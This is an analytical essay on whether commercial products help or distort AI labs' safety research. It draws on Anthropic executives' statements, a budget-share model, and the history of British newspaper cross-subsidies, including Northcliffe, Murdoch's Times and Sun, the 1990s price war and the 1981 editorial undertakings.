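Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lab's products can fit its mission. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that "businesses value trust and reliability", so safety work also helps to sell Claude. Consumer companies, he said, tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He thought this led to feeds of "AI slop" and chatbots that act as girlfriends. He did not object to such products in principle, but doubted that these incentives would produce good ones.

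An executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, particularly programming. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described reliability as whether the model does what the customer told it to do. A model could be reliable in that sense and still be dangerous if the customer had bad intentions.

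The contrast between businesses and consumers also confuses who pays with how they pay. A lab that charges a flat monthly fee for an entertainment app earns nothing extra when a subscriber stays up all night using it, and has to pay for the additional computing. Advertising makes the extra hours valuable. Charging by the token gives Anthropic some reason to like long answers, but businesses can at least compare the bill with the work they got, while someone who has spent three hours with a companion chatbot may find it harder to tell whether it was worth it.

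A more serious problem with Amodei's argument is that revenue from businesses can speed up the race between labs. Kahn reports that most business customers would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. A lab that sells to them has to keep its models among the best, and Amodei said that Anthropic was releasing a significantly better model every three to four months. In late November 2025, it released Claude 4.5 Opus after new models from OpenAI and Google beat its existing ones on some tests. People who want amusement or companionship may care less about having the newest model, so an entertainment product could put less of this particular pressure on a lab.

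Anthropic chooses some products because they speed up its research. Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told Kahn that the company would make versions of Claude for particular professions only if they helped solve a hard problem in general intelligence or created "a flywheel effect" towards superhuman AI. Claude Code qualified because it might write the code for future models. Mowshowitz describes this loop, in which AI helps build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

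Claude Code therefore shares more of its costs with the lab's research than almost any other product could, and by Sinitsyn and Weisbrod's reasoning it is an excellent choice. But it most directly helps research into making models more capable. A defender can reply that better programming tools also help safety researchers, but this works only if safety research speeds up at least as much as the lab's other research.

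### When a bigger budget means more safety work

Both defences assume that a product leaves safety researchers with more than they would otherwise have had. A lab can satisfy this condition even if safety's share of the budget falls. Let *B* be the research budget without the product, and *s*₀ the share of it that goes to safety. The product adds a surplus *P*, after its own costs, and the share becomes *s*₁. Safety spending changes from *s*₀*B* to *s*₁(*B* + *P*), so it rises only if

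*s*₁ / *s*₀ > *B* / (*B* + *P*).

With a budget of $20 billion and a surplus of $5 billion, the right-hand side is 20/25, or 0.8. If the lab cuts safety's share by more than one fifth, safety gets less money than before. The table starts from a share of 20 per cent, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Surplus | Research budget | Safety's share | Safety spending | Other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
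| No product | 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 18% | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 16% | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 14% | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| −5 | 15 | 20% | 3.0 | 12.0 |

In the last row the product loses money. Safety spending falls by a quarter although the lab has kept its promise about the share.

Under this formula, a lab that doubles its budget can nearly halve safety's share and still spend more on safety. But growth cannot make up for every cut. If safety's share fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the most that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got, the lab would need ten times the budget to keep safety spending level.

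Critics will object to the second row, in which safety gains half a billion dollars and other research gains $4.5 billion. If the other research mostly makes models more capable, the lab has added more to the problem than to the solution. Whether that matters depends on the kind of safety work. A method for detecting deception might work on many models, so that sort of research depends on the absolute amount of funding. But each more capable model also needs its own tests and may be dangerous in new ways, so safety testing has to keep up with capability research.

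Anthropic's stated goal in 2023 was to "differentially accelerate" safety work, or speed it up relative to everything else. The second row fails by that standard. The ratio of safety to capability spending is therefore the fairer test for a lab that fears models will advance faster than its ability to control them. But a lab with a good ratio and a tiny budget would not discover much.

Spending ratios can also mislead. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Questions Efficiency of Charity Business Activities* describes research by Tekula, who used the share of income that charities spend on their programmes as a stand-in for their social benefit. Steve Goldberg, who has written a book about philanthropy, objected that this treats all overhead as waste. A reader commenting on *The Thin Mint Effect* (2010), a blog post about similar research, pointed out that any side activity that costs money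 lowers the mission's share of total spending, even if the mission loses nothing.

The same thing would happen in a lab. If it spends $4 billion of its $20 billion budget on safety and then spends another $10 billion to serve customers, safety's share of total spending drops from 20 to about 13 per cent, even though safety spending hasn't changed. A fair comparison would leave out the cost of serving customers and compare safety with the other research the lab could have funded.

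Someone would also have to decide what counts as safety. Anthropic includes training models on human feedback, which makes them both better behaved and easier to sell, but it notes that researchers often argue about whether to count this work. A lab that changed its position on this could greatly raise or lower its safety share while its researchers went on doing the same work.

### Whether there is a surplus

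The first defence fails if *P* is negative, and the labs' overall losses make that look likely. But a reported loss can hide a real profit. Weisbrod noted that this can happen when nonprofits charge shared costs to their side businesses. Between 1991 and 1998, 44 to 52 per cent of the American nonprofits that reported taxable side businesses reported no profit from them, yet few gave them up. Of 473 health organisations that reported no profit in 1993, 427 still reported none in 1997, and on average such organisations had expanded the business.

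Sinitsyn and Weisbrod think most of these businesses did make money. Nonprofits pay tax on their side businesses but not on their mission, so they have a reason to assign costs to the businesses. Earlier research by Joseph Cordes and Weisbrod, which they cite, found that when an organisation earned extra side income, its total wage bill hardly rose, but the wages it reported against that income rose substantially. The evidence that nonprofits did this deliberately was mixed across sectors, but *Behavior of Nonprofit Organizations in For-Profit Markets*, the published version of Sinitsyn and Weisbrod's research, still concluded that the reported losses hid real profits.

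AI labs have no such tax break to protect, and they want investors to see healthy products. If anything, they have a reason to charge shared costs to research, which would make a product look more profitable than it is. We can estimate the product's real cost by asking, as Cordes and Weisbrod did about wages, how much the lab's total costs would fall if the product disappeared. If the lab would have trained the same model anyway, the training is not a cost of the product. But if it trained a bigger model, or trained it sooner, to keep its customers from leaving, some of the training cost belongs to the product and the surplus is smaller.

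Anthropic has a better claim to a surplus than OpenAI. *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing (Parekh, 2026), reports that the company's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion. But Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of the year, and OpenAI is much further from paying for its research out of sales.

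A product that loses money can still bring in cash if investors see it as evidence that the lab has a future. Suppose the product in the table's last row loses $5 billion but attracts $10 billion of investment that the lab would not otherwise have received. That year's research budget rises to $25 billion, just as it would with a profitable product. But unlike profit, the investment gives investors a stake in the lab, and the lab will probably need more money from them later.

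Those claims need not include control. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. But investors without votes can still refuse to invest more, and a lab that expects to ask them again has to consider what they want. In a 2025 message to staff explaining why he was reluctantly seeking money from Persian Gulf states, Amodei wrote that never letting a bad person profit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

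Some investors also have claims on a lab as its suppliers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* summarises an interview in which Amodei defended chipmakers' investments in their own customers, arguing that data centres need a lot of money before they earn any. He thought these deals became a problem when companies made commitments that only very optimistic sales could cover. A lab in that position would find it hard to delay a release for safety reasons, because it would already have committed the income.

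Cash reserves give a lab more freedom to refuse customers and investors. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. That would let the company survive some lost sales or an unhappy investor, but it is less than a sixth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power.

### Where the two cases part

Critics and defenders agree on a good deal. Weisbrod, whose work both sides can draw on, advised nonprofits to avoid commercial activities that "distract them" from providing public goods at a loss. His advice allows for commercial activities that don't distract them. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, and four of these disagreements matter most.

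It is unclear whether popular newspapers changed the serious titles they paid for, or whether those titles would have changed anyway as readers and advertisers left. One way to tell is to look at serious papers that had no popular title funding them, because they faced the same market under different managers.

The first defence also depends on whether editorial firewalls hold, since a lab can treat a product purely as a source of cash only if the people who run the product cannot overrule the people who do the mission's work. We learn little about a firewall when nobody wants to cross it, so the revealing cases are those in which a newspaper's journalists were about to cost its owner money, or in which the owner could replace the editor.

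Nonprofits and social enterprises offer evidence on when commercial income causes mission drift. If Santos and colleagues are right, organisations should drift less when their customers are also the people they exist to help. Microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, is a hard test of this because its borrowers are both its customers and the people it exists to help.

The last disagreement is about whether products change labs' safety decisions. Altman's defence of Sora was about research effort, but an app could leave the research alone and still change a decision about safety. To show that this happened, critics need a case in which a lab shortened a test, released a model early or moved chips away from safety researchers because of a product. Defenders need cases in which a lab gave up sales it badly wanted because its safety staff objected.

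## Popular newspapers and the serious titles they paid for

Critics of newspaper owners say that a popular title ends up changing the serious one it pays for. A serious paper could change for several reasons. If it depends on the popular title's profits, it may have to please whoever controls them. Managers and journalists who move from the popular title may bring their methods with them. The owner may impose his own opinions, which he could do without owning a popular paper. Competition for readers and advertisers may change every serious paper in the same way, including those that never received a subsidy. Only the first two reasons would count directly against an AI lab's revenue products.

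### Northcliffe and The Times, 1908 to 1922

Alfred Harmsworth, later Lord Northcliffe, launched the Daily Mail in 1896 at a halfpenny a copy. This was less than the paper cost to produce, and advertisers made up the difference, according to *Economics* (Hardy, 2020), a history of newspaper finance in Britain and Ireland. Adrian Bingham, a historian of the popular press, describes how the Mail cut back political reporting in favour of short items about crime, health, money and other people's lives. Its posters promised that readers would not find four leading articles, a page of Parliament or columns of speeches, all of which The Times carried.

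Northcliffe bought control of The Times in 1908 for £320,000, when it was close to bankruptcy. Some people feared he would turn it into a threepenny Daily Mail, according to Die Weltwoche's *Napoleon of Fleet Street*, but he promised to respect the independence of its senior staff, whom he called the "Old Gang". *The Drama of Printing House Square* (Harris, 1952) describes what followed, drawing on the paper's official history. For four years Northcliffe did little more than bombard the office with criticism by letter, telegram and telephone, as he did at all his papers. Then he increased his shareholding, and in 1913 he cut the price from threepence to twopence. Sales rose only from 41,000 to 46,000, and the paper lost money. He blamed the staff, sent in his own people and demanded lighter leading articles.

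In March 1914 Northcliffe cut the price of The Times again, to a penny, and sales tripled to about 150,000. The Times adopted mostly commercial practices from the Mail: a low price, modern presses and a clearer layout. Thompson concludes in *Fleet Street Colossus* that Northcliffe left The Times considerable editorial independence, partly because he respected it as an institution, and continued to use the Mail as his personal voice to the public.

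That independence ended in a political dispute. Northcliffe turned against David Lloyd George, the prime minister, who had refused to show him the list of the new Cabinet in advance or to make him a delegate to the 1919 peace conference. Geoffrey Dawson, the editor of The Times, did not share his grievance. Northcliffe sent Dawson proofs of the Daily Mail's leading articles to learn from, and in January 1919 told him to agree with his owner or resign. Dawson left the next month. In his resignation letter, which the Dominion's *Editorship of "The Times"* (1919) summarised for readers in New Zealand, Dawson traced the dispute to Northcliffe's complaint that The Times's policy differed from the opinions Northcliffe expressed in his other papers.

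A critic could fairly say that the Mail's line had replaced The Times's own judgement. But revenue does not explain the change, because Northcliffe was also willing to damage the Mail, his most profitable paper. In May 1915 he used it to accuse Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, of leaving the army short of high-explosive shells. People burned copies at the Stock Exchange, and both sales and advertising fell sharply. Thompson quotes him as saying that he did not care if the Mail's circulation fell to two and that of The Times to one.

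Northcliffe became mentally ill and died in August 1922, a few months after another price cut that lost The Times £1,000 a week. His brother Lord Rothermere, who had run the commercial side of the Mail, offered £1.35 million for The Times and would probably have put Lloyd George in charge of it. John Jacob Astor, a wealthy Conservative MP, gave the paper's former owners the money to match the bid. The Astor family, which had no popular daily, then owned The Times for more than four decades.

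### The Sun's profits and The Times's losses

The Thomson Organisation, a Canadian-owned publishing group, took over The Times from the Astors in the 1960s. Sales rose, but advertisers had been paying to reach wealthy people and would not pay more to reach the new readers, so the paper set about losing some of them. Advertisers had such influence because serious papers relied on them for most of their revenue. Hardy's figures for 1960 put the share at 73 per cent for Britain's serious dailies and 45 per cent for the popular ones, and serious papers could charge almost four times as much for advertising space. An owner who wanted only money therefore had a good reason not to turn The Times into a popular paper.

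Rupert Murdoch bought the Sun in 1969 and The Times and Sunday Times in 1981, under conditions meant to protect their editors. The two serious titles lost hundreds of millions of pounds between the 1980s and the early 2000s, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Times close to 'cresting the hill'*, although newspapers in general were very profitable in those years. Murdoch's companies could move money among themselves, so nobody can trace particular pounds from the Sun to The Times. But the accounts for the year to June 2010 show the usual pattern, with the Times titles losing £45 million while the publisher of the Sun and its Sunday sister, the News of the World, made £88.6 million.

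*The Sun cuts losses to £51.8m while Times Newspapers triples pre-tax profits* (Tobitt, 2022) reports that the titles' financial positions had reversed by the year to June 2021, with The Sun losing money and Times Newspapers making a profit. The figures for later years come from *News UK accounts* (Tobitt, 2023), *The Sun slashes losses as The Times treads water* (City AM) and *Google changes hit revenue at The Sun as losses grow to £53m* (Tobitt, 2026).

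| Year to | Times titles, profit or loss (£m) | The Sun's publisher, profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | −45.0 | 88.6 |
| June 2021 | 34.0 | −51.8 |
| July 2022 | 73.2 | −127.2 |
| June 2023 | 60.9 | −65.8 |
| June 2024 | 61.0 | −18.0 |
| June 2025 | 69.2 | −53.3 |

The Sun's losses make its ordinary business look worse than it is. In the year to July 2022, its publisher set aside £99.8 million for claims that journalists had hacked people's phones, and spent another £27.5 million on related legal costs. Together these account for the whole loss. Without one-off charges and restructuring, the publisher would have earned £15 million before interest, tax and depreciation. Murdoch's American company Fox Corporation reimburses the legal costs, so The Times does not pay for them. In January 2025 the publisher admitted unlawful activities at the Sun. A lab that relies on a revenue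 product could likewise face large bills from it long after the profitable years.

The Sun's ordinary business is shrinking as well. Its publisher's revenue fell by 8 per cent to £273.1 million in the year to June 2025, while revenue at the Times titles rose by 2 per cent to £390.7 million. The publisher partly blamed technology platforms for changing their algorithms and sending it fewer readers.

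The Times recovered by charging for its website, a decision Murdoch made in 2010. Tony Gallagher, its editor, said digital subscriptions now more than cover the cost of about 700 journalists at the two titles (Tobitt, in *Times editor says digital subs now cover cost of 700-strong newsroom*). He said he could not think of another owner who had borne such losses for so long. Gallagher works for Murdoch, but the accounts support his claim about the size of the losses. The serious titles' average editorial staff grew from 554 in 2022 to 651 in 2025, while the Sun's fell from 552 to 530. Some of the growth at the serious titles may come from Times Radio, which belonged to a different company in the 2022 accounts.

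The Times is the best evidence for the defenders of cross-subsidy. It lost money for decades but survived long enough to find readers who would pay for it online, and it now employs more journalists than the paper that used to support it.

But an owner can also spend a surplus on things other than the mission. Murdoch also used the Sun's profits to support Sky television in its battle with a rival satellite broadcaster, according to Anderson (1994), in *Newspaper wars*. By 1987 his British newspapers were making £111.5 million a year, and Hardy says this money fuelled his expansion into American broadcasting and British satellite television.

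Sky also affected what The Times printed. In 1989 Tim de Lisle, who edited its arts page, resigned when the page was remade to promote a deal with Sky. The pressure came from Sky, which was short of customers, rather than from the popular newspaper that was supplying the money. By analogy, a lab's struggling new app could put more pressure on its researchers than an established product that reliably funds the lab.

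### The price war

Murdoch used the subsidy most aggressively in the 1990s, when the Sun and The Times were both losing readers. He cut the price of the Sun from 25p to 20p in July 1993, and the price of The Times from 45p to 30p in September. When the Daily Telegraph cut its price to 30p in June 1994, The Times cut its own to 20p the next day.

At that price The Times lost money on every copy before advertising. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that distributors and shops took 17.5p of the 20p, while paper and printing cost about 15p (Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament). This gives

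20p − 17.5p − 15p = −12.5p a copy,

or £62,500 a day on sales of half a million. Advertising made up some of this. Tony Wright, who opened the debate, put the loss at a minimum of 2p a copy. Both MPs wanted the government to stop the price cuts. Hardy gives an estimate of £175 million for the total cost to Murdoch's company, and says that the Sun's profits subsidised the lower price of The Times.

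The Times increased its sales from 360,000 copies in June 1993 to 724,000 in June 2000. The Independent, a serious paper that journalists had founded in 1986 so that no press baron would control it, fell from 334,000 copies to 277,000 within a year. It ran short of money, and in March 1994 its owners sold it to a group that included the publisher of the Daily Mirror, the Sun's main rival.

Rivals complained that this was predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive competitors out of the market. The Independent, an interested party, reported that Robin Cook, Labour's trade spokesman, had written to the Office of Fair Trading, the competition regulator, that a loss-making paper could afford such cuts only because of profits from its owner's other businesses. The office had already rejected the charge in October 1993, when it found that the first cut to the price of The Times was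 "a calculated commercial decision" and that it would not be justified in treating the cut as predatory (Hansard (1993)). A second complaint also failed, according to The Irish Times' *Fair trading inquiry fudges paper price cutting issue*.

In June 1996 Murdoch cut the Monday edition of The Times to 10p. The Telegraph and the Independent issued vouchers that cut their Monday editions to the same price (The Media Leader's *Price War Summary*). In its fourth inquiry, which ended in May 1999, the regulator found that Murdoch's company had deliberately made a loss on The Times between June 1996 and January 1998 and that this had affected competition, but it did not decide whether the pricing was predatory. The company gave informal assurances that it would justify any long price cut in detail within ten days of making it. The regulator threatened fines or a fuller investigation if a future campaign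 harmed competition (Harrison, 1999, *Murdoch guilty in 'Times' price war*).

Lord Harris of High Cross, a director appointed to protect the independence of The Times, defended the price cuts in the House of Lords. He said cheaper papers had increased total sales of broadsheets, the large-format serious papers, by 12 per cent, or 300,000 copies a day, and that many of the new readers were young (Hansard (1999)). The economist John Kay (1996), in *Price wars*, pointed out that three years of cheap papers had not permanently changed the market. The Independent had survived, and the only paper to close was Today, which Murdoch owned. Hardy attributes that closure partly to Murdoch's desire to win more readers for his other titles, notably The Times.

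In this episode, the subsidy helped The Times at the expense of other serious titles and perhaps of a popular one. A reader who cared about The Times could approve, but anyone concerned with serious journalism in general would have to count the damage to the Independent. Similarly, an AI lab that used the profits from a popular app to sell its main models below cost might take customers from a more careful competitor while its own safety team did very well.

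### The Guardian, BuzzFeed News and the New York Times

The Guardian also depended for decades on the profits of other businesses, but it had a different kind of owner. The Scott Trust, which the paper's owning family set up in 1936, used the profits of the Manchester Evening News, a popular local paper, to cover the Guardian's losses. It later relied on Auto Trader, which carries advertisements for used cars. Peter Bottomley, a Conservative MP, told the Commons in the 1994 debate that the trust existed to keep the Guardian going at a loss, though it sometimes seemed close to making a profit.

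The trust had no shareholders to pay, and Auto Trader published no political opinions and had no newsroom whose editors might expect promotion to the Guardian. The trust eventually sold both businesses and now draws on an investment fund. When it sold the Manchester Evening News in 2010, the popular paper left the group while the Guardian remained under the trust's protection. An AI lab could copy part of this by choosing revenue products that have little to do with its research, but it would then lose the savings from shared costs that make selling its models attractive.

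The Guardian still had to sell advertising. Hardy mentions Guardian Labs, a separate unit that makes articles and videos for sponsors in a style similar to the paper's. He traces the spread of this kind of advertising partly to companies such as BuzzFeed, which attracted young readers through social media.

BuzzFeed, an entertainment company best known for quizzes and lists, paid for a serious newsroom. BuzzFeed News won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021 for its reporting on China's detention camps in Xinjiang. In 2023 BuzzFeed, which was struggling, closed it. The money ran out before the newsroom had much time to drift from serious reporting. Many of BuzzFeed's readers came through social media platforms, which could send them elsewhere, as the Sun later found with its own digital audience.

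A mission that depends on one entertainment product may therefore end even if nobody tries to change it. The Times avoided this because the Sun stayed profitable for long enough. If phone-hacking claims and falling traffic had hit the Sun in the 1990s, when The Times was selling for 20p, Murdoch might have had to choose between the two papers.

The New York Times offers a single subscription that combines news with games, recipes and product recommendations. The company had 11.88 million subscribers in the middle of 2025, and in that quarter it made an adjusted operating profit of about $134 million on revenue of $685.9 million (RTTNews' *New York Times Company posts subscriber count of 11.88 mln*). By the end of the year it had 12.78 million subscribers and was aiming for 15 million by the end of 2027, according to Media Confidential's *NYTimes Added 1.4M Digital Subscribers in 2025* (2026).

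Those figures show that a company can sell puzzles and serious reporting together at a healthy profit, but not how much the puzzles contribute. A subscriber who plays a word game every morning and reads one article a week counts the same as one who only reads the news. A lab that sells one chatbot for both office work and amusement has the same difficulty separating the revenue from each. Unlike in Murdoch's arrangement, the people who play the games often read the news too, so the company has some reason to keep its reporting good enough to justify the price.

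The Times of London does something similar. Its publisher, Christopher Longcroft, told Ponsford that subscribers are less likely to cancel if they play a puzzle or read a newsletter, and its app now shows puzzles and radio alongside the print edition. The idea could have come from New York or almost any other newspaper, and the Times titles would have had reason to adopt it even if Murdoch had never owned the Sun.

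### Whether papers without a popular sibling changed too

If the Sun changed The Times, then The Times should have changed more than serious papers that had no popular sibling. The simplest measure is how many copies each sold. Hardy gives average daily sales, in thousands:

| Paper | National popular daily under the same owner | 1987 | 1997 | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | The Sun | 442 | 821 | 654 | 444 |
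| Daily Telegraph | None | 1,147 | 1,130 | 891 | 466 |
| The Guardian | None | 494 | 428 | 368 | 147 |
| Financial Times | None | 280 | 327 | 441 | 192 |
| The Independent | The Mirror's publisher part-owned it for some years from 1994 | 293 | 288 | 251 | Online only |

The Times sold about as many copies in 2017 as it had thirty years earlier. Over the same period the Financial Times lost 31 per cent of its sales, the Telegraph 59 per cent and the Guardian 70 per cent. Some of the difference must come from the price war, which the Sun's profits helped pay for. Some reflects the papers' choices about the internet, since the Guardian kept its website free while The Times charged. These numbers support the claim that the subsidy kept The Times in business, but we cannot tell from them whether it was still the same sort of newspaper.

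Plenty of evidence shows that serious papers borrowed from popular ones, whether or not they shared an owner. In 1994 the press analyst Roy Greenslade saw a "tabloidization" of the serious papers as they tried to attract younger readers (The Christian Science Monitor's *Newspaper Price War Bites Britain's Vulnerable Dailies*). The Times, the Telegraph and the Financial Times were running travel promotions, and the Independent had a lottery. Hardy credits the Telegraph with one of the earliest and largest ranges of reader offers, and says The Times followed. In 2003 the Independent became the first serious daily to launch a tabloid-sized edition, and The Times launched its own about two months later.

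Serious newspapers carried popular material before there were popular dailies like the Daily Mail, which was founded in 1896. In the 1870s the Telegraph mixed serious news with lurid crime stories, sport and publicity stunts, and by 1877 it sold nearly 250,000 copies a day, more than any other newspaper in the world, according to historians writing in The Conversation.

Greenslade's remark is an impression, and promotions are not the same as journalism. Hardy reports figures from two official inquiries into the press that measure journalism more directly. Serious dailies carried about a quarter more editorial pages than popular ones in 1960, and about twice as many by 1977. Popular papers had once spent three times as much on journalism as serious ones, but by 1977 they spent only one and a half times as much. By these measures, serious papers were putting more into journalism relative to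 popular ones. But the inquiries finished before Murdoch bought The Times, and their page counts did not cover what the pages contained.

A better test would compare the contents of The Times, before and after 1981, with those of a serious paper that had no popular sister title. Suppose, using invented figures, that politics and foreign news filled half of both The Times and the Guardian in 1980, and 35 per cent of The Times and 38 per cent of the Guardian twenty years later. If nothing else distinguished the two papers, the new owner of The Times and the Sun could account for only 3 of the 15 percentage points that The Times had lost, because the Guardian lost 12 without them.

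Anyone counting serious news would need to record its amount as well as its share. A paper that adds ten pages of travel and fashion to twenty pages of news cuts the share of news by a third without dropping any reports. Critics could then call the paper more trivial, while defenders could say it is as serious as before, with extras. People could disagree in the same way about a lab whose safety budget grows more slowly than the rest of its research.

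The evidence from promotions and paper size therefore points mostly to competition. It does not rule out some influence from the Sun, particularly on individual stories, which a page count would miss.

### Owners, editors and money

The charge about staff is harder to support than the one about money. Gallagher edited the Sun before he edited The Times, which is the career path that critics worry about. But he had also edited the Daily Telegraph, so his record does not show that he brought the Sun's priorities with him. The Times titles' newsroom has also grown. Methods have recently moved from The Times to the Sun, which now charges for part of its website, many years after The Times began to do so.

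The critics have a better example in the managers Northcliffe sent into The Times to change how it worked. But he had chosen them himself, and he fell out with Dawson over Northcliffe's own opinions, so it is difficult to separate the influence of popular journalism from the influence of Northcliffe, who had invented much of it.

The Daily Telegraph, a serious paper with no popular sister paper, was making large profits in the early 1990s, and its owner, the Canadian businessman Conrad Black, used them to support his other interests. Max Hastings, who edited the paper for most of that time, concluded that most owners are "moneylogues rather than ideologues", who make decisions for commercial reasons whatever convictions they profess. Although the Telegraph had no subsidy to repay, it still had to answer to an owner who wanted money from it.

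The Observer, a serious Sunday paper, lost money under two owners from outside the newspaper business. The American oil company Atlantic Richfield bought it in 1977 and sold it in 1981 to Lonrho, a conglomerate that had begun in African mining. Tiny Rowland, who ran Lonrho, then clashed with the paper over its reporting of repression in Zimbabwe, where his company had investments. The paper's dependence on Rowland's money and his business reason for disliking the story had nothing to do with popular journalism.

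These cases suggest that the source of a subsidy matters less than who decides whether to continue it. Profits from a popular newspaper, a mine or a used-car magazine can all fund serious reporting. The danger to the reporting depends on what else the owner wants and whether the editor can refuse him. Refusing is harder when the paper loses money, because an editor who needs £45 million a year from the owner has little to bargain with. The Times can now pay its journalists from subscriptions, which puts its editor in a stronger position than his predecessors, but Murdoch's company still owns the paper.

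## Whether editorial firewalls hold

Rules can give an editor some protection against an owner whose money the paper needs. An editorial firewall has to specify who appoints and dismisses the editor, who sets the newsroom's budget, who may give journalists instructions, and who steps in when somebody breaks the rules. An AI lab that wanted to protect its safety staff from its sales staff would need rules on the same points. One of the best documented firewalls is the conditions Rupert Murdoch accepted in 1981 to buy The Times and The Sunday Times, which had legal force and lasted 41 years.

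### The conditions of 1981

Many journalists on the two serious titles did not trust Murdoch. In January 1981 he made several promises to a committee that included both papers' editors. The next day, the chairman of Times Newspapers Holdings read the press a company statement listing them, *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981).

| Matter | What Murdoch agreed to |
|---|---|
| The editor's job | The board can appoint or remove an editor only if a majority of the independent national directors agree |
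| The budget | The board sets a yearly budget after consulting the editors, who hire journalists within it |
| Instructions | Neither the owner nor the managers may tell editors what news or opinion to print, and only the editor or the editor's deputies may instruct journalists |
| Advertising | Editors can refuse any advertisement |
| Enforcement | The independent directors arbitrate disputes, the company writes the promises into its articles of association, and the trade secretary holds a copy |

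The independent national directors were outsiders who sat on the board of the papers' holding company. The existing independent directors had to approve any new one, so Murdoch could not simply appoint his friends. Although he could not tell editors what to print, he kept control of the budget and so could decide how many reporters they could afford.

Harold Evans, then editor of The Sunday Times, had worked under a much simpler arrangement. He described it in *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012), a session of the Leveson Inquiry, which examined the press after the phone-hacking scandal. The previous owner, Roy Thomson, carried a card on which he swore never to interfere with a newspaper's editorial policy, and he read it out to people who complained to him about an article. Nobody could have enforced the promise, but by Evans's account Thomson kept it.

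Australian journalists on the paper warned Evans that Murdoch would not do the same. Evans stayed on the committee to make the guarantees watertight, which he later called a big mistake. He thought he should have campaigned for the Monopolies Commission, then the competition authority, to investigate the sale.

### Harold Evans's departure

Murdoch made Evans editor of The Times, and at first they got on well. Evans said in evidence, reported by Ponsford (2012) in *Sir Harold Evans*, that Murdoch suggested early on that The Times attack the royal family over an increase in its public allowance. Evans checked the figures, found that Murdoch had misread them, and told both him and the editor of the Sun. The Sun printed the story anyway, The Times did not, and Murdoch never mentioned it.

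Relations between Evans and Murdoch worsened in the autumn of 1981, when Evans would not give Margaret Thatcher's government unconditional support. He published an article by the Nobel-winning economist James Tobin and invited a government adviser to reply. Evans said he and Murdoch almost came to blows over dinner that night. When the army took over in Poland, the Times published a two-page account based on messages its reporter had smuggled out in people's shoes. Evans said Murdoch turned to a very short item in the Sun and told him, "That's all you need on Poland." If Evans remembered this correctly, it is unusually direct evidence of an owner using a popular paper as the model for a serious one.

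Evans also accused Murdoch of summoning Times journalists without telling him. When the columnist Frank Johnson objected, Murdoch reportedly said he was talking to Johnson "because the editor's not here". Managers also pressed Evans on the budget, telling him to find 25 redundancies. After he had asked his staff for them, the managers asked for 40 without informing him.

Murdoch gave a different account in the Leveson Inquiry's *Morning Hearing on 25 April 2012* (2012). He said he removed Evans because the home editor, Fred Emery, warned him of an insurrection among the staff. He remembered discussing policy with Evans only once, when Evans offered to print whatever Murdoch wanted. Murdoch said he declined and asked him only to "please be consistent". Evans called this the funniest thing he had heard in a hundred years. The inquiry's lawyer also suggested that Murdoch had told Emery the undertakings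 were "not worth the paper they're written on", which Murdoch denied.

Other evidence supports parts of both accounts. Evans had lost the confidence of some senior colleagues. The London Review of Books' *Cross Words* quotes an account that early in 1982 his deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, and his managing editor both offered to resign. But the paper's sales were 6.7 per cent higher in the second half of 1981 than a year earlier, according to Time's *Evans is out in London*.

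Murdoch agreed under oath that he had asked Evans to leave. The conditions did not let him dismiss an editor without the independent directors' approval, so he asked for a resignation. Evans refused for several days, then resigned on 15 March 1982. The directors did nothing in the meantime. One of them, Lord Robens, told reporters, "We cannot move until somebody presses the button" (The Press, 1982). Evans never asked them to act. Astor wrote a month later in *Owners and Editors* (1982) that nobody had explained why. The company then asked the directors to approve Douglas-Home as the new editor.

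The conditions therefore covered dismissal but not resignation under pressure. An appeal would also have done Evans little good, because if he had won, he would have gone back to work for an owner who wanted him out and still controlled his budget.

The rules failed again the following year, when The Sunday Times bought the rights to forged diaries that it thought were Adolf Hitler's. The historian Lord Dacre, one of the independent directors, examined them and declared them genuine, then began to have doubts shortly before publication. The conditions left the decision to publish to the editor, but Murdoch told the inquiry that he and most of the others involved decided to go ahead, and that he took full responsibility.

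### How the conditions worked later, and how they ended

There is some evidence that the conditions restrained Murdoch. In 2007 he told a House of Lords committee that the law prevented him from instructing the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times. At the Sun, by contrast, he decided major questions, such as which party to support and what line to take on Europe. When Britain voted on leaving the European Union in 2016, the Sun campaigned to leave and The Times to stay.

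The contrast is useful because the same man owned both papers, but The Times also had different readers, whom a purely commercial owner might not have wanted to annoy. Ofcom, the communications regulator, concludes in *Application by News Corp UK and Ireland Limited to release the Undertakings* (2021) that the independent directors had constrained the owner to some extent, but that nobody can know what he would have done without them.

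The directors' clearest success came in 2013. After James Harding resigned as editor of The Times, they refused to confirm the company's proposed editors, John Witherow for The Times and Martin Ivens for The Sunday Times. They worried that the company meant to merge the papers. Witherow and Ivens worked as acting editors for nine months, until the directors had interviewed them and received written assurances. Unlike in 1982, the directors could act without a complaint, because appointments required their agreement.

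The company told Ofcom that the directors had not had to settle any disputes between an editor and the owner in the ten years to 2021. This could mean that the owner had stopped interfering, or that editors had not appealed to the directors when he did. Evans did not appeal in 1982, so that year would also count as one without a dispute.

Murdoch's company, News UK, got the conditions changed in two stages. In 2019 the government replaced them with new undertakings, which let the two papers share journalists and strengthened the arrangements for the independent directors. News UK had argued that the change would not endanger the editors' freedom, in particular because the directors would stay. In February 2021 it asked the government to remove all the undertakings, including those on the independent directors.

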